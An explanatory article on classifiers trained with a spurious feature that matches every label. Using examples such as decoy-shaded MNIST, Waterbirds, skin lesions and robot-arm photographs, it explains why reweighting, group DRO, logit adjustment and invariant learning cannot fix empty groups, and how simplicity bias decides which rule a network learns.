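# Training data in which a spurious feature always matches the label: why reweighting fails, and what masks and counterfactual examples add

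## What is perfectly confounded training data?

Training data are perfectly confounded when a misleading feature matches the label in every example, so a classifier that relies on the feature is never wrong on the training data. Training adjusts a classifier until its answers match the labels, such as the diagnoses attached to scans. Any feature that goes along with the label can help with that, even one that has nothing to do with the task. For instance, chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. Lee, Yao and Finn note in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) that a classifier can learn to look for the drain, and that it then does worse on patients who haven't been treated yet. In most datasets, a misleading feature accompanies the label most of the time but not always.

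Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) give an example in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They added a 4 × 4 pixel grey swatch to a randomly chosen corner of each image in MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In the training images, the swatch has the shade 255 − 25y, where y is the digit and 255 is white. A zero gets a white swatch, a three gets shade 180 and a nine gets a nearly black 30. In the test images, the shade is random.

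A classifier can now get every training image right in two ways. It can read the shape of the digit, or it can find the swatch, take its shade s and compute the label as (255 − s)/25. Ross and colleagues created this ambiguity on purpose, and a network they trained in the usual way did far worse when the shades were random.

### The vocabulary

The label is the answer the classifier should give, here the digit. The core feature, here the shape, is the one the task's designer wants the classifier to base that answer on. The spurious feature, here the shade of the swatch, predicts the label in the training data but not when the classifier is in use.

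Which feature is core and which is spurious depends on what the classifier is for. A second dataset from Ross and colleagues illustrates this. Its images are 5 × 5 pixels in four possible colours. In every image of class 1, the four corner pixels share one colour and the three pixels at the top middle all differ in colour. In class 2, neither condition holds. A corner rule and a top-middle rule both separate the classes, and nothing in the images makes one of them the right rule. With the digits, we know shape matters because we know what digits are, but the training set would look the same if the task were to identify shades.

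A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), for example, two labels and two kinds of background make four groups. An empty group is a combination that occurs in use but never in training. In the notation of *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023), where y is the label and z is the spurious value, p(y, z) is zero in the training distribution and positive in the test distribution. The label and the spurious value may each appear in training separately. The decoy digits contain many sevens and many swatches with shade 180, but no seven with a swatch of that shade.

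A counterexample is an example whose spurious feature points to the wrong label. A seven with a swatch of shade 180 would be one, since 180 is the shade for threes. Ross and colleagues show a similar test image, which their network classifies as a three because of the swatch.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the model with the lowest average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the label. The average hides failures on rare groups, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. This figure depends on how a paper forms its groups, which matters when comparing papers. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) uses the ten labels as the groups on its own version of the decoy digits, which gives ten accuracies,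 while pairing every digit with every shade would give a hundred.

### Where the empty groups lie

A table with labels as rows and spurious values as columns shows which combinations a training set lacks. Three patterns recur in the literature, and they differ in how much uncertainty they leave about which feature defines the label.

In the coloured digits of Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, each class has one colour of its own. Only the diagonal of the table has anything in it. Here it is for three of the ten digits, with made-up colours:

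| Label | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | filled | empty | empty |
| 1 | empty | filled | empty |
| 2 | empty | empty | filled |

With ten digits and ten colours, the full table has 100 cells, of which 90 are empty. The decoy digits have the same table, with shades in place of colours. Lee and colleagues produce the pattern from real photographs. They take Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and keep only the waterbirds on water and the landbirds on land, which leaves two of the four cells filled. This diagonal table is perfect confounding in the strict sense, because the spurious feature determines the label and a rule that uses only that feature makes no training errors.

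Tsirigotis and colleagues study photographs of a robotic arm that holds a coloured object, where the classifier has to name the object's shape. Their training sets contain every shape and every colour but only some of the pairs. With two colours for each shape, one possible table is this:

| Label | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | filled | empty | filled |
| Sphere | empty | filled | filled |
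| Cone | filled | filled | empty |

Colour no longer determines the label, since a red object may be a cube or a cone. A classifier that uses only colour gets about half of the training images right, so training pushes it to learn something about shape. It may still not learn the intended rule. For example, a classifier that labels red objects with a point as cones and all other red objects as cubes fits all the training images, but it labels a red sphere as a cube.

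Gaps like these are hard to avoid outside the laboratory. Tsirigotis and colleagues observe that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes behind an image, so no realistic sample covers them all. Ten attributes with five values each make almost ten million combinations. Most of these gaps are harmless because most attributes are unrelated to the label, but gaps do harm when the missing combinations leave an attribute correlated with the label.

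The remaining pattern has a single empty cell. Dermatologists' photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) include many with a colourful patch, often a plaster, next to the lesion. Rieger and colleagues count 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant lesions, with patches in roughly half of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones:

| Label | Patch | No patch |
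|---|---|---|
| Benign | about 9,700 | about 9,700 |
| Malignant | 0 | 2,282 |

Every photograph with a patch in this training set is benign, but so are about 9,700 photographs without one, so the network has to learn something about lesions to classify the photographs without patches. It can still learn to answer "benign" whenever there is a patch and examine the lesion otherwise. This hybrid rule fits every training image but misses every malignant lesion with a patch beside it, which is about the worst error a skin-cancer classifier could make. Heo and colleagues list only three groups for this dataset because it has no malignant images with patches. Worst-group accuracy measured on these photographs therefore leaves out the group that would expose the hybrid rule.

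Researchers also leave one combination of label and spurious feature out of a dataset on purpose. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) includes a coloured-digit set in which the four combinations of label and colour make up 50, 0, 10 and 40 percent of the examples.

### Why 99 percent is a different case

Most work on spurious features uses datasets that contain at least a few examples of every combination of label and spurious feature. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Sagawa and colleagues also use a set of celebrity faces with 1,387 blond men among 162,770 images, and a set of 206,175 sentence pairs whose smallest group has 1,521 examples. Each of these groups is only around one percent of its dataset, but it provides counterexamples that a training method can find and use.

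*Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) puts a number on the strength of the correlation for two labels and two attribute values. Its κ is the share of examples in which label and attribute agree:

κ = (agreeing examples) / (agreeing examples + disagreeing examples)

The experiments use values of κ from 0.5, where the attribute carries no information about the label, to 0.99. Out of 1,000 examples, κ = 0.95 leaves 50 counterexamples and κ = 0.99 leaves 10. Perfect confounding is κ = 1, which leaves none. The experiments do not include this value.

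*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests a reweighting method on coloured digits with fewer and fewer counterexamples. Worst-group accuracy is 98.4 percent when counterexamples make up 20 percent of the training data, 98.0 percent at 10 percent, 97.3 percent at 5 percent and still 95.1 percent at 1 percent. This gradual decline can't be extrapolated to zero, because reweighting works by giving counterexamples more influence, and at zero there are none to reweight.

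κ can also mislead in the other direction. Count a benign lesion with a patch and a malignant lesion without one as agreeing, and the skin-lesion data come out at roughly 0.55, barely above no correlation at all. Yet one group is empty. The overall strength of a correlation and the presence of gaps are separate facts about a dataset, and only the table shows the gaps.

Even when every group has training examples, a large network can memorize the few counterexamples and keep using the spurious feature for everything else. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports networks that often got perfect training accuracy on the rare groups but did poorly on the same groups in validation and test data. These networks fail to use information that the training data contains, but that information is missing when a group is empty.

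### A model with two weights

A very small model shows what is missing. Let the label y be +1 or −1. Each example has a core input x1 = y and a spurious input x2 = 2y. The model is a weighted sum, f = w1·x1 + w2·x2, and the loss on an example is the squared error (f − y)².

Putting in the inputs gives f = w1·y + w2·2y = (w1 + 2·w2)·y. Since y² is 1 for both labels, the loss becomes

(f − y)² = (w1 + 2·w2 − 1)²

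The label cancels out, so every example, positive or negative, imposes the same condition, w1 + 2·w2 = 1, however many examples there are. With two unknowns and one equation, the perfect solutions form a line in the plane of weights. That line includes the intended rule, w = (1, 0), the purely spurious rule, w = (0, 0.5), and every mixture of the two.

The four groups are the two labels paired with x2 = +2 and x2 = −2, and the two in which the signs of y and x2 differ are empty. A counterexample from one of them has x1 = y as before but x2 = −2y. On such an input the model gives (w1 − 2·w2)·y. For any solution on the line, 2·w2 equals 1 − w1, so this is (2·w1 − 1)·y, and the answer has the right sign only when w1 is above one half. The solutions below all have zero training loss:

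| Solution | w1 | w2 | w1² + w2² | Output on a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 1 | 0 | 1 | y |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0 |
| Smallest norm | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6y |
| Spurious feature only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −y |

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The gradient of the loss is 2·(w1 + 2·w2 − 1) times the vector (1, 2), so every step is a multiple of (1, 2). Weights that start at zero can only move along that direction, and they reach the line of perfect solutions at w = (0.2, 0.4). This is the solution closest to zero, meaning it has the smallest norm. It is right on every training example, but it outputs −0.6y on every counterexample, which has the wrong sign. If all four groups are equally common in use, its average accuracy is 50 percent and its worst-group accuracy is 0.

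Held-out data from the same source does not help choose between models, because its examples repeat the same equation. Lee and colleagues make this point for models in general. They define the ε-optimal set of a data distribution as all the models whose expected loss on it is at most ε, where ε is small. Any two models in the set give nearly identical predictions on data from that distribution, so neither the training data nor a validation set from the same source gives a reason to prefer one. In the two-weight model, the set for ε = 0 is the line.

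One counterexample would add the condition w1 − 2·w2 = 1, and the two equations together have a single solution, w = (1, 0). Lee and colleagues illustrate the same point with cows that always stand on grass and camels that always stand on sand. One labeled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to tell an animal classifier from a background classifier.

Without such an example, the choice between the rules has to come from outside the training data. Training always picks some rule, because gradient descent stops somewhere on the line, but the stopping point depends on the scale of the inputs and the starting point, not on the purpose of the task. Someone who knows that purpose has to supply the missing condition, for instance by marking the swatch as irrelevant, making the missing examples or labelling a few new ones.

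### Other names

Papers use several names for this situation, and the names differ in scope. Lee and colleagues use "complete correlation" or "complete spurious correlation" for data in which the attribute predicts the label with perfect accuracy, as in the diagonal table. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses "perfect spurious correlation" for data from which certain groups are entirely absent. Read literally, that definition also covers the skin lesion data, where the presence of a patch predicts the label but its absence does not. Tsirigotis and colleagues call the task of handling unseen combinations "systematic generalization". They note that earlier work used the same term for coloured digits in which every pair of colour and digit does appear in training, so the term alone does not show whether a group is empty.

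Underspecification is the broadest of these terms. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors that perform equally well on held-out data. Perfectly confounded data always cause underspecification, but a procedure can also be underspecified when every group has examples. The paper's 2020 preprint gives the elementary example of a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, and the two-weight model reduces to such a system.

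The preprint also connects the problem to a lack of positivity, a requirement in causal inference that is also called overlap. To estimate what a drug does for a certain kind of patient, a researcher needs some patients of that kind who took it and some who did not. For the digits, positivity would mean that every digit appears with every shade at least sometimes.

Papers on the milder problem use different terms. A counterexample is called a bias-conflicting sample in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) and a minority example in many other papers. "Shortcut learning" and "Clever Hans" both describe a model that has come to depend on the spurious feature. These terms are often used on the assumption that counterexamples exist. For example, the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as one in which the same attribute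 occurs with more than one class, whereas each shade in the decoy digits occurs with only one.

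## Why do reweighting and group DRO fail when a group is empty?

Reweighting and group DRO are the usual remedies for a spurious feature when researchers know each training example's group. Both make small groups count for more during training, which is impossible for a group with no examples.

Reweighting divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data. If p(y, a) is the share of examples with label y and spurious value a, and ℓ is the loss on one example, the method minimizes

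average over all training examples of ℓ / p(y, a)

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies this objective. In Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training photographs, each photograph in a group of n gets a weight of 4,795 / n, so every group has the same total weight. The 56 photographs that show a waterbird on land each get a weight of 4,795 / 56, or about 86.

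Group DRO drops the overall average and minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

maximum over groups g of (average loss on the examples in g)

Sagawa and colleagues derive this by assuming that the data the classifier will meet in use are a mixture of the training groups in unknown proportions. They look for the model with the lowest loss under the worst mixture. That mixture always consists of a single group, so it's enough to compare the groups' losses. Their training algorithm keeps a weight for each group. When it draws an example, it raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the model with a step proportional to the group's weight.

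With examples in every group, these methods can help a great deal. Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method on their three datasets and got these worst-group accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Celebrity faces | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

### The weight of an empty group

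If Waterbirds had only ten waterbirds on land among its 4,795 photographs, each would get a weight of about 480. If it had only one, that photograph would get a weight of 4,795, and the group would still supply a quarter of the objective. With none, computing the weight would mean dividing by zero. The program never does this division because there is no example to weight, so training continues without an error, and the group's contribution drops from a quarter to zero.

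Reweighting relies on importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another. Let L(y, a) be a model's average loss on the group with label y and spurious feature a. The average loss in use is the sum of p_use(y, a) · L(y, a) over all groups, and the weighted training loss is the sum of p_train(y, a) · w(y, a) · L(y, a). The two sums agree term by term if w = p_use / p_train, which requires p_train to be positive wherever p_use is. Tsirigotis and colleagues point out that missing combinations break this condition, which makes the simple weight 1/p inappropriate for them. An empty group's term in the training loss is zero whatever its weight.

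For the same reason, reweighting can't weaken the link between the spurious feature and the label where that link is perfect. Weights change how much each filled cell in the table of labels and spurious values counts, but the empty cells stay empty. In the skin-lesion photographs, for example, each of the two benign groups gets a weight of about 2.2, and the malignant lesions without a patch get about 9.5. The extra weight on malignant lesions may well teach the network more about lesions. But every patch in the reweighted data still appears with a benign lesion, so the rule "benign if there is a patch, otherwise examine the lesion" still fits perfectly.

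Another way to balance groups is to cut the larger ones down to the size of the smallest. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found this much more effective than reweighting for large models. In Waterbirds, this method would keep 4 × 56 = 224 photographs, under five percent of the data. If a group is empty, the smallest size is zero, so no examples are left.

Group DRO needs an average over the examples in each group, which is 0/0 for an empty group, so empty groups have to be left out of the maximum. On the decoy digits, only ten of the hundred groups remain, and each contains all the images of one digit, so the worst group is just the worst digit. If eights are hard to read, group DRO puts more weight on eights, but a classifier that uses only the swatch is already right on every eight. Keeping weights for all hundred groups during training doesn't help either. The algorithm never draws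 an example from the empty groups, so their weights only shrink each time it rescales, and the groups on which the classifier will do worst in use end up with the least weight.

Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding a bonus of C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, because models generalize less well from small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 percent. The bonus grows without limit as n approaches zero, but it doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so for an empty group it provides no gradient for training.

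### The two-weight model again

In the two-weight model of the previous section, every example has the same loss, (w1 + 2·w2 − 1)². Give the positive examples a weight u and the negative ones a weight v, with equally many of each. The reweighted loss is

(u + v)/2 · (w1 + 2·w2 − 1)²

For any positive u and v, this is zero exactly when w1 + 2·w2 = 1, as before. The weights also don't change which solution training reaches. Training starts from zero, where the gradient is −(u + v) times (1, 2). With u = v = 1 and a step size of 0.1, one step reaches w = (0.2, 0.4). With u = 1 and v = 9, the gradient is five times as long, and one step with a step size of 0.02 reaches the same point. Group DRO compares the losses of the two classes, which are equal at every point, so it follows the same gradient.

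In a large network, weighting the examples differently changes the path that training takes, and the path can end at a different classifier. Group DRO and ordinary training can therefore score differently on perfectly confounded data, and the section on the decoy digits reports how group DRO did there. Any difference is a side effect of the training path, because the objective has the same value for the shape rule and the swatch rule.

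Group DRO can also fail when every group has examples, and the remedy for that failure doesn't work for empty groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained large networks until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. On the celebrity faces, ordinary training and group DRO then both reached 41.1 percent worst-group accuracy. A model with zero loss on every example minimizes both the average loss and the worst-group loss, so the two objectives no longer differ. A much stronger penalty on large weights kept the networks from fitting every example. Reducing the loss on one group could then increase it on another, and group DRO reached 86.7 percent worst-group accuracy, compared with 37.8 percent for ordinary training.

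Adding such a penalty to the two-weight model, λ·(w1² + w2²), gives the solution

w = (1, 2) / (5 + λ)

The penalty shrinks both weights but keeps their ratio. On a counterexample the output is −3y / (5 + λ), which has the wrong sign however strong the penalty is. Penalizing only w2 would push training towards the core feature, but that requires knowing that x2 is spurious.

With a single counterexample, the only perfect solution is w = (1, 0). Training reaches it with any positive weight on the counterexample, and a larger weight only gets it there faster.

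### Methods that look for counterexamples

Labelling every training example with its spurious value is expensive, so several methods try to find the counterexamples without those labels. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains one model in the ordinary way, with some regularization, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. These should include the counterexamples, because the first model is expected to rely on the spurious feature.

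On perfectly confounded data, a first model that relies on the spurious feature makes no errors, so there are no examples to upweight and the second model repeats ordinary training. Stopping the first model early would leave some errors, perhaps on untidy digits. But each of those images still has the swatch that belongs to its digit, so giving them extra weight favors the swatch rule as much as the shape rule.

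*Learning from Failure* (2020) trains two networks side by side. The biased one uses a loss that favours the examples it already finds easy, which strengthens whatever it learned first. The other network is the one meant for use. For each example, its weight is

(biased network's loss) / (biased network's loss + other network's loss)

Suppose the second network has a loss of 0.69 on each of two examples, as a classifier does when it gives two labels equal probability. If one is a counterexample on which the biased network has a loss of 5, its weight is 5 / 5.69, or 0.88. If the other fits the spurious rule and has a biased loss of 0.01, its weight is 0.01 / 0.70, or 0.014. The counterexample counts about sixty times as much. In perfectly confounded data, every example fits the spurious rule and gets a weight near 0.014, so the weighting just slows ordinary training.

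The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) classifies Learning from Failure as a method that trains a final model to differ from an intentionally biased one. It does this by weighting the training examples, so it needs examples on which the biased model fails.

### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment uses the known link between spurious value and label during training and removes it afterwards. A classifier computes a score for each label, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Let h(x)_y be the network's score for label y, and p(y | a) the share of training examples with spurious value a that have label y. During training the method uses

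probability of y given x and a ∝ exp( h(x)_y + log p(y | a) )

and in use it predicts from h(x) alone. The added term already accounts for what the spurious value reveals about the label, so the network has to supply the rest. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, estimate the term with a biased network and report an average improvement of 5.5 percentage points over earlier methods. They state their assumption openly: the spurious correlation is present in the majority of the training data.

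Now let the spurious value determine the label. For an example with label y and spurious value a, p(y | a) is 1, and p(k | a) is 0 for every other label k. Since exp(h + log p) equals p · exp(h), the probability of the correct label is

1 · exp(h(x)_y) / [ 1 · exp(h(x)_y) + sum over other labels k of 0 · exp(h(x)_k) ] = 1

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, so it is zero for every network. Its gradient is therefore also zero, and training does not change the network.

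The loss approaches this limit quickly. Take two labels and a network that is badly wrong, with a score of −3 for the correct label and +3 for the other. The table gives its loss on an example for different strengths of the link between the spurious value and the label:

| Share of examples with this spurious value that have this label | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 6.00 |
| 90% | 3.82 |
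| 99% | 1.62 |
| 99.99% | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 |

When the spurious feature matches the label in 99 percent of examples, a network with equal scores for both labels has a loss of 0.01 on a matching example and 4.6 on a counterexample. Each counterexample therefore adds more to the total loss than the 99 matching examples that go with it. With no counterexamples, the match rate is 100 percent and the loss is zero.

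Rounding the zeros up to small positive numbers restores a gradient, but the gradient isn't useful. The loss then falls whenever the correct label's score rises, and the network can raise that score by using either the swatch or the shape.

Tsirigotis and colleagues prove that logit adjustment with known spurious values maximizes a lower bound on group-balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in all groups. They expect the method to also handle combinations of label and spurious value that are missing from training. But one step in their proof divides by p(y, a), which gives zero divided by zero for an empty group, so the proof doesn't cover that case.

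### Several training environments

Another approach, invariant learning, uses data from several environments, meaning sources such as different hospitals. The core feature should have the same relation to the label in every environment, while a spurious feature's relation to the label may vary. Invariant learning therefore penalizes a classifier when the relation between its features and the label changes between environments.

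Invariant learning works only if the relation between the spurious feature and the label varies across environments. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) formalize this requirement as falsity exposure in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* If some information in the spurious feature has the same relation to the label in all environments, the condition requires that information to be useless for predicting the label. They prove that if the condition fails, the best solution under invariant learning still uses the spurious feature.

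Perfectly confounded data always violate the condition. If every training example with a swatch of shade 180 is labeled "three", the same is true in any subset of the data. Adding data from a second hospital where examples with that shade are labeled "seven" would make the environments differ, but the combined data would have two labels for one shade and would no longer be perfectly confounded.

In the two-weight model, the penalties used by V-REx and invariant risk minimization don't favor the core feature. V-REx penalizes the variance of the average loss across environments. Every environment has the same loss, (w1 + 2·w2 − 1)², so the variance is zero for every choice of weights. Invariant risk minimization multiplies the output by a number s and penalizes the squared slope of the loss with respect to s, measured at s = 1. That slope is 2 · (w1 + 2·w2 − 1) · (w1 + 2·w2), which is zero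 for every solution with zero training loss.

Some methods create the environments themselves by splitting the training set into examples that agree with a biased reference model and examples that contradict it. If the data are perfectly confounded, the second part is empty. Chen and colleagues show that such a split can fail even when counterexamples exist. In their example, two spurious features of different strength both predict the label. The split exposes only the stronger one, so the classifier keeps using the weaker one.

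### Robot-arm photographs with missing colours

Tsirigotis and colleagues test several of these methods on their robot-arm photographs, where the classifier has to name an object's shape. Their dataset, sMPI3D, has six shapes and six colours, which makes 36 combinations. The training set has 180,000 photographs, in which each shape appears in only C colours, with C between 2 and 5. The test set has 54,000, spread evenly over all 36 combinations.

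They gave every allowed combination the same number of photographs, so the inverse-frequency weights are all equal here and reweighting is identical to ordinary training. They repeated each experiment on five different random choices of combinations. The average accuracies on the test set, in percent, are:

| | C = 2 | C = 3 | C = 4 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images from combinations seen in training | 33.3 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
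| Ordinary training | 31.9 | 47.7 | 71.9 | 83.1 |
| Group DRO | 31.2 | 46.0 | 69.7 | 82.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 31.9 | 48.9 | 67.8 | 83.3 |
| Logit correction | 31.3 | 45.0 | 61.7 | 94.6 |

Most of the scores are close to the share of test images from seen combinations. The simplest explanation is that the networks classify the seen combinations almost perfectly and get nearly all the others wrong, which would be worse than guessing. With two colours per shape, a network that was perfect on the seen combinations and guessed at random on the rest would score about 44 percent.

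A rule from the previous section can explain this. It uses colour to narrow the possible shapes to those seen with that colour in training, and uses shape only to choose among them. With C = 2, each colour occurs with two of the six shapes in training, so the rule misclassifies every object of that colour with any of the other four. Group DRO can't correct this even with the true colour labels, because the rule makes no errors in any group that has training examples.

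Logit correction with five colours per shape (C = 5) is a clear exception, at 94.6 percent. Each shape is missing only one colour, so the training signal covers most comparisons between shapes within each colour. At C = 2, adjustment by the true shares would compare only the two shapes seen with a given colour and ignore the scores of the other four. But logit correction scores below ordinary training at C = 3 and C = 4, so it doesn't improve steadily as each shape appears in more colours. Tsirigotis and colleagues' own method scores 59.6 percent at C = 2, and they attribute its gain on this dataset to self-supervised pretraining, which a later section covers.

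The experiment did not test perfect confounding, where each shape has only one colour (C = 1). In that case, a network that used only colour would be right on the 16.7 percent of test images that pair colour and shape as in training. The results at C = 2 make it unlikely that group DRO would do better, but no one has measured it on these photographs.

### What happens as counterexamples run out

Coloured digits allow a closer look at the approach to zero, because the experimenter can set the share of counterexamples. In the version that Tsirigotis and colleagues use, each digit has its own colour in most images, and the remaining images are spread evenly over the other nine colours. The test set pairs digits and colours at random, so a classifier that uses only colour gets 10 percent. The table gives the group-balanced accuracy in percent:

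| Share of counterexamples in training | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 84.2 | 76.3 | 68.8 | 63.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 80.6 | 71.0 | 61.9 | 52.5 |
| Logit correction | 91.2 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 71.3 |

Tsirigotis and colleagues copied these figures from earlier papers, taking the group DRO and logit correction rows from Liu and colleagues. Small differences between rows may therefore reflect different set-ups, but the decline within each row is large. On a set of small photographs in which each class has its own kind of image noise, group DRO falls from 57.3 to 33.4 percent over the same range.

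If 0.5 percent of a training set of 60,000 digits are counterexamples, there are 300 of them, or three or four in each of 90 groups. Reweighting gives these few images very large weights, and a large network can simply memorize them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues measured this effect with reweighted training on the celebrity faces. Their smallest network misclassified 25.6 percent of the worst group's test images. As they widened the network, its training error fell to zero and its worst-group test error rose above 60 percent.

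In simulations with 3,000 data points, larger models did worse on the worst group when the majority was large and the spurious feature was less noisy than the core feature. Larger models did better when the groups were equal in size, and replacing the spurious feature with noise also removed the harm. The proposed explanation is that models tend to learn solutions that need little memorization. Using the spurious feature and memorizing the exceptions takes less memorization than using a noisy core feature. The fewer exceptions there are, the less a model that uses the spurious feature has to memorize, and with no exceptions it needs no memorization.

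As with the reweighting results in the previous section, the gradual decline in the table can't be extrapolated to zero.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Most newer methods try to do without group labels, but many still need counterexamples in the training data. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for spurious features by checking whether some examples of a class lie closer to the centre of another class in the network's feature space. If most circles are red and most stars are purple, a purple circle would be such an example. The paper's data model assumes that the spurious value matches the label with a probability strictly between 0.5 and 1, and the method skips any class in which it can't find both a majority and a minority. On perfectly confounded data it would skip every class, unless some images lay closer to the wrong centre for another reason, such as untidy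 handwriting.

*FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) builds on the memorization that Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues described. It gives each training example a few neurons of its own, in the hope that the network will memorize exceptions there, and switches those neurons off at test time. On the celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy was about 45 percent with these neurons on and about 80 percent with them off. If the training data contain no exceptions, the shared neurons can learn the spurious rule, and switching off the others does not remove it.

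Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, select a small part of the training data that represents all groups well. On Waterbirds, ordinary training on 10 percent of the photographs, chosen this way, raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33 percentage points. The method assumes that each class has a majority and a minority group. To score the difficulty of the core feature, they train a biased model and then a second model whose loss includes the logarithm of the biased model's probabilities, which is again logit adjustment. If the biased model gives the correct label a probability near 1 on every training image, the second model's loss is near zero on all of them, and the scores can't be used to rank the images by difficulty.

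*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) extends group DRO to cover changes within groups as well as in their proportions. For each example, the method finds the most damaging point within a fixed distance in the network's feature space and trains on that point with the original label. Jo, Kim and Chae describe it as adapting to new group proportions "without introducing entirely new groups", and they draw training examples from every group. In principle, a large enough distance around a seven with its usual swatch could include the features of a seven with a different swatch, which belongs to an empty group. But the distance covers changes to the shape in the same way as changes to the swatch, and nothing in the method specifies which of the two should leave the label unchanged.

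## Which rule does a network learn when two rules fit every example?

When two rules fit the training data equally well, a network usually learns the easier one, a tendency called simplicity bias. In the two-weight model, the spurious input had the advantage only because it was larger. In larger networks, how easy a rule is to learn depends on more than the size of its input.

### A digit above a car or a truck

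Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset called MNIST-CIFAR to study this. Each image has a handwritten digit in the top half and a small colour photograph in the bottom half. In one class a zero always sits above a car, and in the other a one always sits above a truck. Either half is enough to classify all 50,000 training images.

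To find out whether a trained network uses the digit or the photograph, they shuffled one of the two across the images, which breaks its link with the label, and left the other alone. All four standard image networks they tested used only the digit. Shuffling the digits scrambled the networks' scores, while shuffling the photographs had essentially no effect. The networks could have learned from the photographs, since one of them reached 95.4 percent accuracy on cars and trucks alone.

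Shah and colleagues also used artificial data in which they could define a feature's simplicity exactly, as the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. The simplest feature needs one threshold to separate the classes, while a harder one, in which the classes alternate in five bands along a line, needs four pieces. With one simple feature and 249 harder ones, all perfectly predictive, a wide network used only the simple one. In another experiment, they added noise to the simple feature so that it predicted the label only 95 percent of the time. Networks still relied on it alone, although the harder features predicted the label perfectly. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs made the networks use the harder features.

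### Which of several matched cues a network learns

On the toy colour dataset of Ross and colleagues, the network learned the corner rule rather than the top-middle rule every time they trained it from new random weights. They identified the rule by checking which pixels most affected the output. The two rules look about equally hard to a person, and Ross and colleagues don't explain why the network learned the corner rule. They could switch it to the top-middle rule with masks, which the next section covers.

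In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple objects whose colour, scale, shape and orientation all matched the label, so the cues were perfectly confounded. They then tested the networks on every combination of the cues. Three very different kinds of network all relied mainly on colour, with accuracy near 100 percent when colour defined the right answer. When any other cue defined it, two of the three scored 33.3 percent, which is chance for three classes. The order of preference varied little over ten random starts. When colour was removed from the matched cues, the networks relied mainly on scale. On photographs of faces, they used ethnicity more than gender or age.

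Scimeca and colleagues estimated how complex each cue is by finding the smallest network that could learn it. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation took more than 273,000, and none of the networks they tried fully learned it. This matches the networks' order of preference. They also took networks that already used shape, shifted the weights by a random amount, and trained them on the confounded images. The larger the shift, the more often the networks ended up using colour. Solutions that use colour seem to take up much more of the space of possible weights, which would explain why networks with different random starting weights learn the same cue.

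When two features both match every label, a network may learn to rely on the one that was easier to read from its inner layers before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found in *What shapes feature representations?* that colour was the easiest feature to read from untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture. Networks trained on data in which two of these features matched the label perfectly favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. In a separate experiment, a network even favoured an easy feature that was right 80 percent of the time over a harder one that was right 90 percent.

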